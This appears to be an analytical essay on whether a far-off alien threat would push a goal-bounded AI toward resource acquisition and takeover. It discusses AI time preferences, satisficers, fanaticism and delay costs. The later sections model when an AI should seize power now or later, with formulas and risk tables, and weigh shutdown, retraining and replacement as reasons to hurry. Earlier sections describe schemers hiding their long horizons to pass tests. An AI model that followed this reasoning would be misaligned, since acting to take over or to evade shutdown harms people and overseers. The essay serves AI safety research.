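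Suppose no AI could take over, or seize control of its own reward, within the next six months. A reward-on-the-episode seeker whose episodes are shorter than that would have no reason to help with a takeover, since it would gain nothing before its episode ended. If it found evidence that other AIs were planning a takeover, and reporting them earned a reward, it would report them. A schemer with a goal that extends past the six months would have a reason to prepare for one from the start.

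Carlsmith's argument about AI takeover applies to much shorter goals than the argument about aliens does. A ten-year goal extends far beyond a six-month episode, and on his argument this could be enough to make a takeover attractive. But the chance of aliens arriving within ten years is about 3 in a billion, so an AI with such a goal might be very dangerous to people and have practically no reason to think about aliens. The alien argument applies only to goals that last at least millions of years, with hardly any discounting of the future.

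He also explains why the two kinds are hard to tell apart by testing. Developers can give an AI an "honest test", in which bad behavior really does earn the most reward in the current episode. A reward-on-the-episode seeker will take the offer and reveal itself, but a schemer may turn it down because it expects a much larger gain later. Goal horizons are hard to measure for the same reason, since an agent with a very long horizon has the most to gain from hiding it.

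### The time preferences of current models

Experimenters have mostly measured time preferences in AI models the way psychologists measure them in people, by offering a choice between less money sooner and more money later.

In *EconEvals* (2025), 16 models chose for a user between $100 immediately and a larger sum after a month, six months, a year or five years. The researchers varied the later sum in small steps, asked each question 20 times, and switched the order of the options in half of the trials. The yearly interest rate that best matched each model's choices ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with GPT-5 at 4.9% and Claude 4.5 Opus at 5.3%. All but one of the models scored at least 0.80 out of 1 for consistency, and newer models tended to score higher. In a test of six models, giving the user any of 36 different names made no significant difference, and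 the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation.

If an AI discounted its own goal at these rates, it should expect to lose about 3 to 8 billionths of the goal's value to aliens. But we might learn little about the AI's own goals from these rates, because the models were choosing for a user. Anyone with money now can invest it, so a sensible adviser would use something like a market interest rate. A person can prefer $100 today to $103 next year and still want her grandchildren to live in a peaceful world.

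The shape of the discount curve may matter more than its steepness. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), models chose between $1,000 immediately and between half and 30 times as much after one to 60 months. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, on which a reward *t* days away is worth

1 / (1 + *kt*)

of its immediate value. Across models, the hyperbolic curve fitted better as the models got larger, and the ordinary exponential curve fitted worse.

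A hyperbolic curve falls quickly at first and then very slowly. Rios-Sialer and colleagues estimated *k* with a standard questionnaire for people and found values below 0.005 for language models, against about 0.013 for humans. At 0.005, a reward loses half its value in 200 days, but the decline then slows so much that the distant future keeps substantial weight. If an AI with this curve wanted to keep a car red for a billion years, it should expect to lose about 1.3% of the goal's value to aliens. That is more than 400,000 times the expected loss for an AI that discounts exponentially at 1% a year, even if that AI's goal has no end date. If the hyperbolic discounter's goal has no end date, its expected loss approaches 100% as it looks further ahead. An AI could therefore be impatient about next month and still have a stake in the next billion years. However, the curve was fitted over five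 years, and no experiment supports extending it to a billion. The calculation shows only how much depends on the part of the curve that nobody has measured.

Other experiments cast doubt on whether many models have a stable time preference. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models chose between smaller, sooner payments and later ones of about $25, $55 or $85. A consistent chooser should wait more often when the extra payment is larger and the delay is shorter. Most models, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern. Two models with weak or irregular trends, Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, are small, which may partly explain the contrast with the larger commercial models in *EconEvals*.

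Prompts can also change the answers. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) offered 12 models choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and told them to be future-oriented or present-oriented in different trials. Only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini adjusted their choices strongly in the intended direction. These two also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister, and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer every time, while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o gave varying answers to identical questions. Some models, including GPT-4o, discounted the future more steeply when told to be future-oriented.

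Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran the test that comes closest to the red-car cases, because it included deadlines. They gave Qwen3-4B 960 investment prompts, each offering $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum, up to $500,000, in ten years. When a prompt set a deadline between one and five years away, only the six-month option could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B still chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on which option was listed first. Of the 30 models they tested, only leading commercial ones, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed at longer deadlines.

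Capable models can therefore respect an end date that a person states, as in "paint the car by Friday." This ability is weaker evidence about how they would treat a goal of their own or an instruction without a date.

The same team also looked inside Qwen3-4B and found that it represents time horizons in ordered clusters, from seconds to centuries. Adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity roughly tripled its odds of preferring long-term answers to short-term ones, and the opposite change made it favor short-term answers. If the technique works in larger models, developers might be able to shorten an AI's horizon directly. Even in this small model, though, a larger change made the output worse.

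### Whether training will produce far-reaching goals

No company sets out to build an AI with a goal for the year one million, so such a goal would have to be a side effect of training.

One reason to expect goals without an end date is that training may not distinguish them from the same goals with one. Carlsmith describes an AI that developers reward for collecting gold coins. If coins are the only gold objects in training, an AI that wants any kind of gold will score just as well. Similarly, an AI that wants coins before the episode ends and an AI that wants coins at any time will behave alike in training if nothing they do in one episode affects the next. The goal without an end date is also simpler to state, because it doesn't specify when to stop. This applies Yudkowsky and Soares's argument about lazy AIs to time.

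Developers may also want some long-range goals. A company that wants an AI to maximize its long-run profit can't wait 20 years to grade each decision, so it will reward choices today that look good for the long run. If the graders are good enough, the AI may score best by actually caring about the company's distant future. But that future is decades away at most, and a model could learn to care about it without caring what happens in a million years.

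Training also works against some far-reaching goals. An AI that gives up reward in the current episode to gain something later will score worse than one that doesn't, and training will tend to change it. Thinking about the distant future also takes effort without earning reward. When several copies of a model work on connected tasks and developers score each separately, a copy that neglects its own task to help the others also loses reward.

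This pressure acts only on goals that affect behavior in training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motives that could all produce highly rewarded behavior. An AI could seek something close to being rewarded or deployed, seek a later consequence of having influence, or have a patchwork of narrower motives that happens to work. An AI in the second family could behave well throughout training so that it would be deployed and gain influence. Reward alone would not show which family a model belonged to.

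An AI whose own wants are short-term and easy to satisfy might still acquire a long-term goal after training. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that an ambitious long-term goal may need to arise only once, in one running copy of a model, and could then spread to other copies through shared memory or context. It might arise by chance, or because someone gave one copy a very ambitious task.

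Both sides' arguments are more persuasive for goals that last months or years than for the ones the alien argument needs. A goal about next year could easily change what an AI does in a training episode, so training can reward or punish it. A goal about the year one million would almost never change what the AI does, so training would neither teach nor remove it. Whether an AI had such a goal would depend on how its goals happened to extend beyond anything it had experienced. The most likely results are probably a goal that fades out soon after the time spans covered in training and a goal with no time limit, and it is hard to see what would give an AI a horizon of exactly 10,000 years.

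If so, the average horizon of AI goals matters less for the alien argument than the fraction of AIs whose goals have no time limit. The experiments so far cannot estimate that fraction because their longest delay is ten years. Offered $20,000 in six months or $500,000 in ten years, a model whose goals extend a century would make the same choice as one whose goals have no time limit.

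## Whether a very small risk still moves a maximizer

If expanding civilizations exist, an AI that wants its car red for a century has about a 3 in 100 million chance of losing it to aliens. A person would ignore a risk that small. Her chance of dying in a road accident this year is thousands of times higher, and she has other uses for her time and money, while an AI that cares only about the car has no other use for its resources.

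Suppose the AI has secured the car against everything except a one-in-a-billion threat, and that controlling another galaxy would halve that threat. Taking the galaxy would raise the expected score from 0.999999999 to 0.9999999995. The AI has no other use for the galaxy, so it should take it. This is the endless pursuit of certainty that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The same reasoning applies to a threat of one in a trillion. Lower odds make the gain smaller, but there is still a gain as long as taking the resources doesn't set back the goal.

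### The risk of acquiring resources

Acquiring resources also carries a risk for the goal. People might wreck the car while fighting the AI, or a self-copying spacecraft might malfunction and come back. Expansion helps the goal only when the losses it prevents, *p* × *r*, exceed the risk it adds, *c*.

For the century-long goal, *p* is 3 in 100 million and *r* is at most 1. The threat of aliens therefore justifies a plan only if the plan would make the AI lose its car less than about once in 33 million attempts. If the extra resources would repel only half of all arrivals, the limit is once in 67 million. The true limit is probably stricter, because we see no expanding civilization nearby. For a million-year goal, the limit is about once in 3,300 attempts.

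Few plans for seizing power are that safe. A reader of *Satisficers want to become maximisers* pointed out that trying to take over the world would provoke opposition and might fail, so an easily satisfied agent might prefer to make modest requests. A maximizer that wants one red car might likewise prefer to ask a car's owner for permission to paint it, and she might well agree.

The AI wouldn't necessarily lose its car if the takeover failed, though, because people who switched the AI off would have no particular reason to repaint the car. If only one failure in a hundred led to the loss of the car, the takeover could fail up to 3 times in a million and still be worth attempting.

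The risk also shrinks as the AI becomes more powerful. In a comment on Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one in a billion chance of being seriously inconvenienced by humanity. He gives no calculation for these figures. If *c* were one in a billion, expansion would be worth the risk even for the century-long goal, provided that the extra resources repelled more than about 3% of arrivals. Christiano also thinks that a weak AI, by contrast, might find that killing most people was the easiest way to win a conflict. For a century-long goal, then, aliens could affect the decision only if the AI already had almost nothing to fear from people.

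Even a powerful AI can't be more certain of a plan than of the reasoning behind it. If it sees a one-in-a-million chance that it has badly misjudged how people would respond, and that mistake would lose it the car, this risk alone is 33 times the limit. The AI might be equally mistaken about what is in the sky, which would raise *p*. But the hidden aliens of the zoo hypothesis would probably be billions of years ahead of it, so more resources would hardly help.

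Developers could make a takeover less attractive by giving the AI what it wants. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that they should consider this for unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy, as long as they haven't caught the AI behaving dangerously. If an AI trusted its developers to look after the car for a century, it could gain only protection from threats they couldn't handle by taking over. Aliens would be one such threat, and protection from them would raise the car's chance of surviving by at most 3 in 100 million.

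### Which threats come first

A car faces many risks that are far more likely than aliens. An ordinary car lasts about 20 years, so its chance of being scrapped is around 5% a year. Asteroids about a kilometer wide hit Earth roughly once in 500,000 years, and asteroids about 10 kilometers wide, like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs, hit roughly once in 100 million years.

| Threat | Rough chance per year | Compared with aliens |
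|---|---|---|
| The owner scraps the car | 5% | 170 million times as likely |
| An asteroid about 1 km wide hits Earth | 2 in a million | 7,000 times |
| An asteroid about 10 km wide hits Earth | 1 in 100 million | 33 times |
| Aliens arrive, if expanding civilizations exist | 3 in 10 billion | — |

A kilometer-wide asteroid could disrupt the climate everywhere but would probably miss the car, so the second row overstates the danger to the car. A 10-kilometer asteroid would threaten the car anywhere.

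The Sun doesn't fit in the table because it is predictable. It brightens by about 10% every billion years, which will make Earth unsuitable for complex life in about a billion years, and it will swell into a red giant in about 5 billion. If expanding civilizations exist, the chance that one reaches Earth is about 26% before complex life ends and about 78% before the red giant stage. For an AI that thinks their existence is 58% likely, these figures fall to 15% and 45%. An AI with an endless goal must therefore plan for the Sun, and has a nearly even chance of having to deal with aliens before the red giant stage.

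These threats require different defenses. Telescopes and a few spacecraft could find and deflect asteroids. To escape the Sun, the AI could move the car to a small star that will shine for trillions of years. Both projects need only a small part of our galaxy's resources. Neither would do much to stop a civilization that already held many galaxies, though a base at a second star would be a first step.

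People are harder to rank because the threat they pose depends on what the AI does about them. Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real rival. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than securing all of the AI's infrastructure against such a rival, or monitoring people well enough to stop them from building it. Another commenter replied that several superintelligent police AIs for each person would use little energy compared with people's bodies, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources.

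Christiano estimates that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. He concludes that even a very weak preference about whether people survive would outweigh this gain. Soares replies that his own essay covers only an AI that is completely indifferent to people.

A maximizer uses each additional unit of resources where it reduces total risk most. It would start with its owner and other people, then deal with asteroids, and turn to aliens only after it ran out of more effective ways to reduce risk. If Christiano is right that security against humanity takes few resources, that could happen quickly, and the 3 in 100 million risk from aliens might become one of the largest left. A maximizer might therefore still act on the risk from aliens, but it would already have decided how to treat people for other reasons.

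### How much defense is enough

Even an AI that prepares for aliens might not need the whole reachable universe. How much it needs depends on how quickly the benefit of extra defenses falls as it builds more, and nobody knows this for a war between civilizations. Two simple models with invented figures give very different answers.

In the first, each additional star system that the AI fortifies halves the remaining chance of losing the car but adds a one-in-a-billion chance of an accident that destroys it. For a billion-year goal, the chance of an arrival is 26%, so fortifying the first system lowers the chance of loss by 13 percentage points. The 27th lowers it by about two in a billion, which is still worth the risk. The 28th would lower it by slightly less than one in a billion, so the AI stops at 27. With a century-long goal, it stops at four.

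In the second model, only relative strength matters. The AI's chance of holding off the aliens is its share of all the galaxies that the two sides control:

*x* / (*x* + *y*)

where *x* is the number of galaxies the AI holds and *y* is the number the aliens hold. Suppose that *y* is a million, which is about one expanding civilization's share in Hanson's model, and that each galaxy the AI takes adds the same one-in-a-billion risk of an accident. An AI with a billion-year goal would want about 15 million galaxies. It would run into its neighbors long before it had that many, so in practice it would never choose to stop. But an AI with a century-long goal would not take even one, because the first galaxy would reduce its risk by only 3 in 100 trillion.

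Both results depend on the risk of an accident staying above zero. Bostrom argues that self-copying probes would let an AI expand using little material, but a plan that uses little material can still be risky. Suppose that every star system the AI settles has an independent one-in-a-trillion chance of producing a faulty copy that destroys the car. Settling 100 billion systems, roughly one galaxy, would bring the total chance to about 10%. The AI could reduce this by having its copies check one another. If it could eliminate the risk, it would have no reason to stop in either model.

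### Agents that are not maximizers

A satisficer with a 99% standard doesn't need to defend a century-long goal against aliens, because they hardly affect its chance of success. But if it is sure that expanding civilizations exist, the chance of an arrival passes 1% after about 34 million years. A satisficer that wants the car red for longer than that, or forever, then can't meet its standard without defenses. To keep the car red for a billion years, it has to prevent about 96% of the expected losses, which gives it a reason to gather resources on an enormous scale.

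Armstrong objects that a satisficer also has no reason to hold back when its standard is easy to meet. In *Defining a limited satisficer*, he says that the usual definition allows many harmful kinds of behavior. An AI could paint the car and stop, or conquer the galaxy and then paint the car, and the rule allows either plan if both have at least a 99% chance of success. One of his readers noted that if making ten paperclips takes nearly the same effort with or without killing all humans, a satisficer may choose whichever plan it thinks of first.

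Another reader suggested that a satisficer should consider its options in order of effort and harmful side effects. To keep a room at the right brightness, it would consider adjusting the curtains long before launching a satellite to block the Sun, and would almost never get to destroying the Sun. This would prevent needless expansion only if the designers could measure effort and harm correctly. It also wouldn't stop a satisficer from expanding if its easy options all fell short of its standard.

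Armstrong lists properties that a safe satisficer should have. It would not have a large impact on the world for a small gain, effectively help a maximizer that shared its goal, or effectively resist an agent trying to make its goal fail. An AI with the last property would let hostile aliens have the car. But these are properties Armstrong wants such an AI to have, and a reader pointed out that an ordinary satisficer would use everything it had to stop such an opponent.

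Requiring the AI to keep its expected score above the standard at all times creates a different problem. In the discussion of his 2011 post, Armstrong said that such an AI would blind itself or turn itself off once it reached the standard, since its estimate could not fall without new information. An AI guarding a car might therefore stop looking for aliens.

*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* introduces a research project on agents that try to bring an expected value to a given target rather than maximize it. If the target were a 99% chance that the car is red, reaching 99.9% would miss it, so the agent would have no motive to go further. If the goal had no end date, the agent could still need a large defense to reach 99%.

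Designers could instead penalize the AI for effort. Suppose it earns one point for keeping the car red and loses a trillionth of a point for each star system it uses. Defending a century-long goal against aliens can gain at most 3 hundred-millionths of a point, so the AI would never use more than 30,000 systems for it. But for a billion-year goal, the same penalty allows up to 260 billion systems, more than a typical estimate of the number of stars in our galaxy.

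A rising penalty works better. If the AI loses a trillionth of a point for the first system, two trillionths for the second, three trillionths for the third and so on, the limit is about 245 systems for the century horizon and 720,000 for the billion-year horizon. As with laziness, the AI might get around the penalty by building another AI that isn't subject to it, so the designers would have to count the resources used by everything the AI creates.

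### Fanaticism

The idea that a tiny probability can justify enormous effort also troubles philosophers who study human choices. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying woman with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years, with a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years at 99.8%, and keeps multiplying the years by ten while cutting the probability by about 0.1%. Each exchange looks like a good deal. After 50,000 of them, she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

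Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, which means that it would give up any sure thing for an arbitrarily tiny chance of something good enough.
- It is timid, which means that it sometimes rejects any gain, however large, to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- It denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

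Many philosophers call recklessness "fanaticism." Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, includes disasters in the definition, so fanaticism also implies that for every bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse.

Bradley Monton proposes in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. He argues that people who maximize expected value will, in some situations, almost certainly end up poor and close to death for no good reason. An AI that followed his rule and ignored any chance below one in a million would not prepare for aliens if its goal lasted less than about 3,300 years.

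How much the rule ignores depends on how the AI divides up its risks. In any one year, the chance of an arrival is 3 in 10 billion, so an AI that considered each year separately would ignore aliens forever. If it considered a billion years together, it would find a 26% chance of losing the car. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* lists arbitrariness among the main objections to such rules, along with the complaint that they ignore some unlikely events that matter. In a lottery with a billion tickets, for example, each ticket's chance of winning is below one in a million, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody will win.

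Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that people who ignore small probabilities can be led through a series of choices that costs them money for nothing. Suppose that an AI ignores risks of one in a billion or less. If a coin toss tomorrow comes up heads, its car will have a 2 in a billion chance of being destroyed unless it is guarded. If the coin comes up tails, there will be no danger. The AI has a contract to buy a guard for $10 if the coin comes up heads. Before the toss, the risk to an unguarded car is only one in a billion, so the AI ignores it and pays $1 to cancel the contract. If the coin then comes up heads, the risk rises to 2 in a billion, and the AI buys the guard for $10. Whichever way the coin lands, the AI ends up $1 worse off than if it had kept the contract.

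The underlying problem is that ignoring small probabilities violates Independence, the principle that if one option is better than another, mixing each with the same third possibility should not reverse the preference. Kosonen considers several ways to avoid being exploited, but concludes that the problem makes the rule less plausible.

Martin Smith's *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* defends a different rule, which still sets some risks aside as negligible but doesn't use a minimum probability to choose them. "Normic" refers to what would normally happen, so an AI might dismiss an alien arrival because it would be abnormal, without having to decide how low a probability must be to ignore it.

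Rounding down would not necessarily make an AI safer for people either. The AI would also ignore any risk in its own plans that fell below the threshold. If a takeover had a one in 10 million chance of going wrong, the AI would treat it as safe, and any other reason for wanting power could then be enough to make it try.

Other philosophers accept fanaticism because the alternatives seem worse. If the value of good lives has an upper limit, for example, the value of saving someone today could depend on how many happy people lived in ancient times or in distant galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas count this strange dependence among the main drawbacks of timidity. Hayden Wilkinson defends fanaticism with a related argument, which Russell calls the Indology argument. Someone who rejects fanaticism may prefer one option even though she knows she would prefer the other whatever she learned about ancient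 India.

Beckstead and Thomas reply that recklessness has serious problems of its own. A reckless agent prefers even the smallest chance of an infinite reward to any certain finite reward.

An AI with a bounded score avoids most of this dispute. Beckstead and Thomas show that someone who maximizes expected value is reckless exactly when there is no limit to how valuable an outcome can be. If the score is 1 when the car stays red and 0 when it doesn't, an alien threat with probability *p* can lower the expected score by at most *p*. Nobody could persuade the AI to accept a 2 in a billion risk of losing the car by describing a worse disaster with a probability of one in a billion, because losing the car is already the worst outcome it recognizes. The objection about remote events is also weak here, since what happened to other cars doesn't affect the value of this one.

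The limit has to apply to the score itself, not to its expected value. A reader of Armstrong's post compared an agent that is satisfied once its *expected* number of paperclips reaches nine with an agent that gives no credit for paperclips beyond the ninth. The first would accept a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, because the expected number is ten. The second would reject that gamble and make nine.

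Even a goal about one car has no maximum score if the AI earns a point for every year the car is red, with no discounting. Such an AI would give up a guaranteed billion years for a one-in-a-million chance of 10 million billion years. Discounting at 1% a year restores a limit, because all future years together are then worth only about 100 points. An AI that discounts this way would accept the first three exchanges of the devil's tickets but refuse the fourth, because 1,000 years already gives it nearly all the possible value, and 10,000 years would not be worth another 0.1% risk.

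That refusal is timid, and the red-car AI in the alien argument is timid in the same sense. It would pass up any number of additional red cars to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk to the one it has. Unlike a person who did this, the AI gives up nothing it values when it uses a galaxy for defense, so an objection to fanaticism does not apply to its behavior.

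## Whether a far-off threat is a reason to act now

An AI that wants a car kept red forever may well want a million galaxies eventually, but it need not want them this century. Similarly, a 25-year-old woman who wants a comfortable retirement will need savings eventually, but that need gives her almost no reason to start saving on Monday instead of Tuesday. The sixth premise of the alien argument is that the AI must start now, because starting later would be too late or do less good. To test this premise, we need to know how much territory the AI would lose by delaying and what else might happen to it while it waits.

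### What a century's delay costs

If an alien civilization 488 million light-years away and an AI on Earth both start expanding today at half the speed of light, their frontiers will meet in 488 million years, 244 million light-years from Earth. This ignores the expansion of space. In the six-step case of Hanson's model, 488 million years is the 25th-percentile meeting date.

If the AI starts a century late, its frontier is always 50 light-years behind where it would have been. The two frontiers close that gap together, so each covers half of it, and the border ends up 25 light-years closer to Earth. That is about 1 part in 10 million of the distance. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so the AI loses about 3 parts in 10 million of the volume on that side. In general, if the frontiers would have met after *T* years, a delay of *τ* years costs a share of

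1 − (1 − *τ*/2*T*)³

which is about 3*τ*/2*T* for short delays. The speed drops out as long as both sides travel equally fast.

Even if nobody else is expanding, starting late puts some galaxies out of reach, because the expansion of space is accelerating. Ord (2021) estimates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in 5 billion each year, which is roughly three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars a second. The proportion lost each year is nearly the same for any travel speed between 2% and 100% of the speed of light.

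The table below compares the two kinds of loss. The middle column uses Ord's figures, and the right-hand column applies the formula to the meeting in 488 million years.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost if nobody else is expanding | Share of the volume lost on the side facing the aliens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 in 10 billion | 3 in a billion |
| 100 years | 2 in 100 million | 3 in 10 million |
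| 1 million years | 0.02% | 0.3% |
| 10 million years | 0.2% | 3% |
| 100 million years | 2% | 28% |
| 1 billion years | 20% | All of it |

The aliens would reach Earth after 976 million years, which explains the last entry. Having a neighbor makes the loss from a short delay about 15 times as large, but the loss from waiting a century is still almost nothing. An AI with a goal that has no end date would have to start within some millions of years.

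Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, argues that the loss of whole galaxies should not push humanity toward "a grand strategy of haste", because what matters is the proportion lost. Waiting a year would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a successful launch by one part in 5 billion. This holds even for an agent that values every galaxy equally, since it would give up three galaxies for a slightly better chance at 20 billion.

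An AI guarding a car values galaxies only for the protection they give, so it loses even less by delaying. Suppose its chance of holding off the aliens is its share of all the galaxies the two sides control. Losing a small fraction of its galaxies then lowers that chance by at most a quarter of that fraction. A century's delay would lower the chance by at most 8 in 100 million, even if the aliens were certain to come.

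Similar figures appear in the debate about whether an AI that had taken over would let people live. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. It puts the AI's loss at "probably well less than one billionth" of the resources it would ultimately reach. Ord's rate supports this, since the AI would lose only a fifth of a billionth from a full year of delay. If an alien neighbor limits the AI's territory, though, the AI loses 3 billionths for each year of delay, and the loss stays below one billionth only for delays of up to about four months.

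A reader of the notes objected that even if sparing Earth meant giving up only one galaxy in a billion, the AI would still lose a whole galaxy, just as someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents doesn't fill 1% of her pantry with apples. The reply was that an AI that cared slightly about people would give up a billionth or a trillionth of its resources for them, while an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not. An AI that cares only about one car is of the second kind, so it would accept even a tiny delay only if waiting benefited the car.

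### How quickly an expansion could start

An early start would matter more if a launch took a very long time to prepare. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates how long it would take to send self-copying probes to every reachable galaxy. It uses only designs that fit known physics, although nobody can build most of them yet.

In their plan, machines take the planet Mercury apart to build a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun. The machines begin with one square kilometer of solar panels on Mercury. A tenth of the captured energy is used to launch material into space, where it takes five years to become collectors that supply more energy. This feedback speeds up the work, so the whole planet is taken apart in 31 years and 85 days, most of it in the last four years.

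The swarm then powers launchers that fire the probes, each carrying a 30-gram device that can copy itself on arrival. The probes must carry fuel to slow down, and the kind of fuel determines their weight and speed.

| Fuel for braking | Weight of each probe | Launch speed | Bright galaxies within reach | Time for the swarm to collect the launch energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 35 tonnes | 50% of light speed | 116 million | 30 minutes |
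| Fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The 30-gram device is the most optimistic part of the plan. Armstrong and Sandberg chose its weight by comparison with acorns and bacteria. When they assumed a 500-tonne device based on a 1980 design instead, the collection times rose to between about 750 and 11,400 years.

Their plan also includes a much longer delay than a century. The dust inside our galaxy may be too thick for probes at these speeds, so they suggest staging points a few thousand parsecs outside it. That is roughly 10,000 light-years, so at half the speed of light the first leg alone would take about 20,000 years. They consider this negligible on a cosmic scale, and an extra century on Earth hardly matters by comparison.

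An AI could not skip the industrial stage by secretly launching a single probe. Launching one of the 35-tonne probes would take about 10²¹ joules with a launcher that wastes half its energy. That is about two and a half years of human energy use, based on Ord's figure of about 12 trillion watts. The AI would first need either a large industry in space or control of much of the energy on Earth.

### Waiting for a colder universe

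Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) argue in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that a civilization can gain enormously by waiting. They offer this as an explanation of why we see no aliens, and call it the aestivation hypothesis, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

The argument starts from Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information takes at least

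*kT* ln 2

of energy, where *k* is a constant and *T* is the temperature of the surroundings that absorb the waste heat. The coldest surroundings available on a large scale will be the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang. It is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero and keeps cooling as space expands, until it reaches a floor in about 1.4 trillion years. The same energy would then pay for about 10³⁰ times as many erasures. A civilization that wants to compute as much as possible should therefore save its energy until then.

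This is an argument for delaying the use of resources. Sandberg and colleagues expect such a civilization to expand first, because an earlier launch reaches more galaxies, and then sleep. In a footnote, they consider civilizations that never expand. If used late enough, Earth's mass alone would power more computation than burning the whole observable universe today, so a civilization with bounded goals could satisfy them by waiting at home. But they add that staying at home is risky because expansive civilizations may be around, which is also the alien argument for acquiring resources.

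Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the argument for waiting until the sky is colder to compute. They say a computer does not have to release its waste heat into the sky. The universe is full of matter that is far from its most disordered state, such as hot objects near cold ones, and this matter can absorb the disorder that computing creates. One bit of unused order erases one bit of error at any time, whatever the temperature of the sky.

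On this account, a civilization gains nothing by waiting before it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up the order in it. The cooling sky gives it another reason to take more matter, even if that matter is cold and inert. It could use the matter to insulate a box enclosing part of the background radiation, then release its waste heat into the box. It could recover that heat later, which it could not do if the heat had escaped into open space.

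Both sides favor taking resources early but disagree about when to use them. Neither argument makes the next century important, because a century's delay still loses the same small fraction of the territory. Little is wasted in the meantime, since Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star turns only about 0.07% of its mass into light over its whole life.

An AI guarding a car could not stay dormant until the sky reaches its lowest temperature. If expanding civilizations exist, they will probably arrive long before then, within the next several billion years, and the AI's defenses would have to work when they came.

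### Taking power now or later

Collecting resources on this scale would usually mean taking control from people first. The AI therefore has to consider how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how that would change if it waited. Let

- *s₁* be the chance that an attempt now would succeed
- *s₂* be the chance that a later attempt would succeed
- *h* be the chance that the opportunity closes while the AI waits
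- *G* be what a successful attempt gains for the goal, including protection from aliens
- *d* be the share of that gain lost by starting later

If a failed attempt and a missed opportunity leave the AI equally badly off, it does better to act now when

*s₁* × *G* > (1 − *h*) × *s₂* × *G* × (1 − *d*)

The gain *G* appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

*s₁* > (1 − *h*) × *s₂* × (1 − *d*)

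A greater threat from aliens raises the value of taking power now and the value of taking it later by the same factor, so it affects the AI's choice between them only through *d*.

For a delay of a century, *d* is tiny. Suppose aliens are the only reason to want power, and the extra resources would repel half of all arrivals. The gain from taking power is then half of *p*, the chance that aliens arrive within the goal horizon. The delay reduces that gain by at most 8 hundred-millionths of *p*, so *d* is about 1.5 in 10 million, whatever the value of *p*. If taking power would also protect the car from people or asteroids, *d* is even smaller.

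If nothing could close the opportunity, waiting a century would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of success only from 50% to 50.00001%. In practice, the opportunity may close during the wait, and the AI has to weigh that risk against its improving odds. If an attempt now has a 50% chance of success, waiting is better unless the chance that the opportunity closes is higher than the figure on the right.

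| Chance of success later | Highest risk of closure worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 60% | 17% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 44% |
| 99% | 49% |

A failed attempt might also be worse for the car than a missed opportunity, because people who had just defeated an AI might scrap everything connected with it. If they had never had to fight one, they would probably leave the car alone. That would make waiting more attractive than it looks in the table.

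### Shutdown, retraining and rival AIs

The strongest reasons to hurry are those that could make *h* large. Developers may shut an AI down, replace it with a newer model, or retrain it so that it no longer cares about the car. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that one of these happens, and that an attempt now has a 50% chance of success. To justify waiting five years, the AI would have to expect its chance of success to reach 85%. No improvement could justify waiting seven years, because the AI would have less than a 50% chance of still being able to try.

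In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky explains why an AI with modest wants might be especially likely to be replaced. He writes that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, Meta or a dozen startups would keep building AIs.

Replacement would threaten an AI that wanted its car red for 20 years just as much as one that wanted it red forever. Developers could also reduce the AI's incentive to act before it is replaced without changing its goals. Redwood Research notes that some existing models have shown signs that they may prefer not to be retired. A developer could promise to store a retired model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, and to run it again later. An AI that believed the promise would have less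 reason to act before its retirement, although storing the weights wouldn't keep the car red in the meantime.

The car might also not survive the wait, since its owner would probably scrap it long before a century had passed. But the AI could ask the owner to keep the car in a garage, which is easier than taking over the world.

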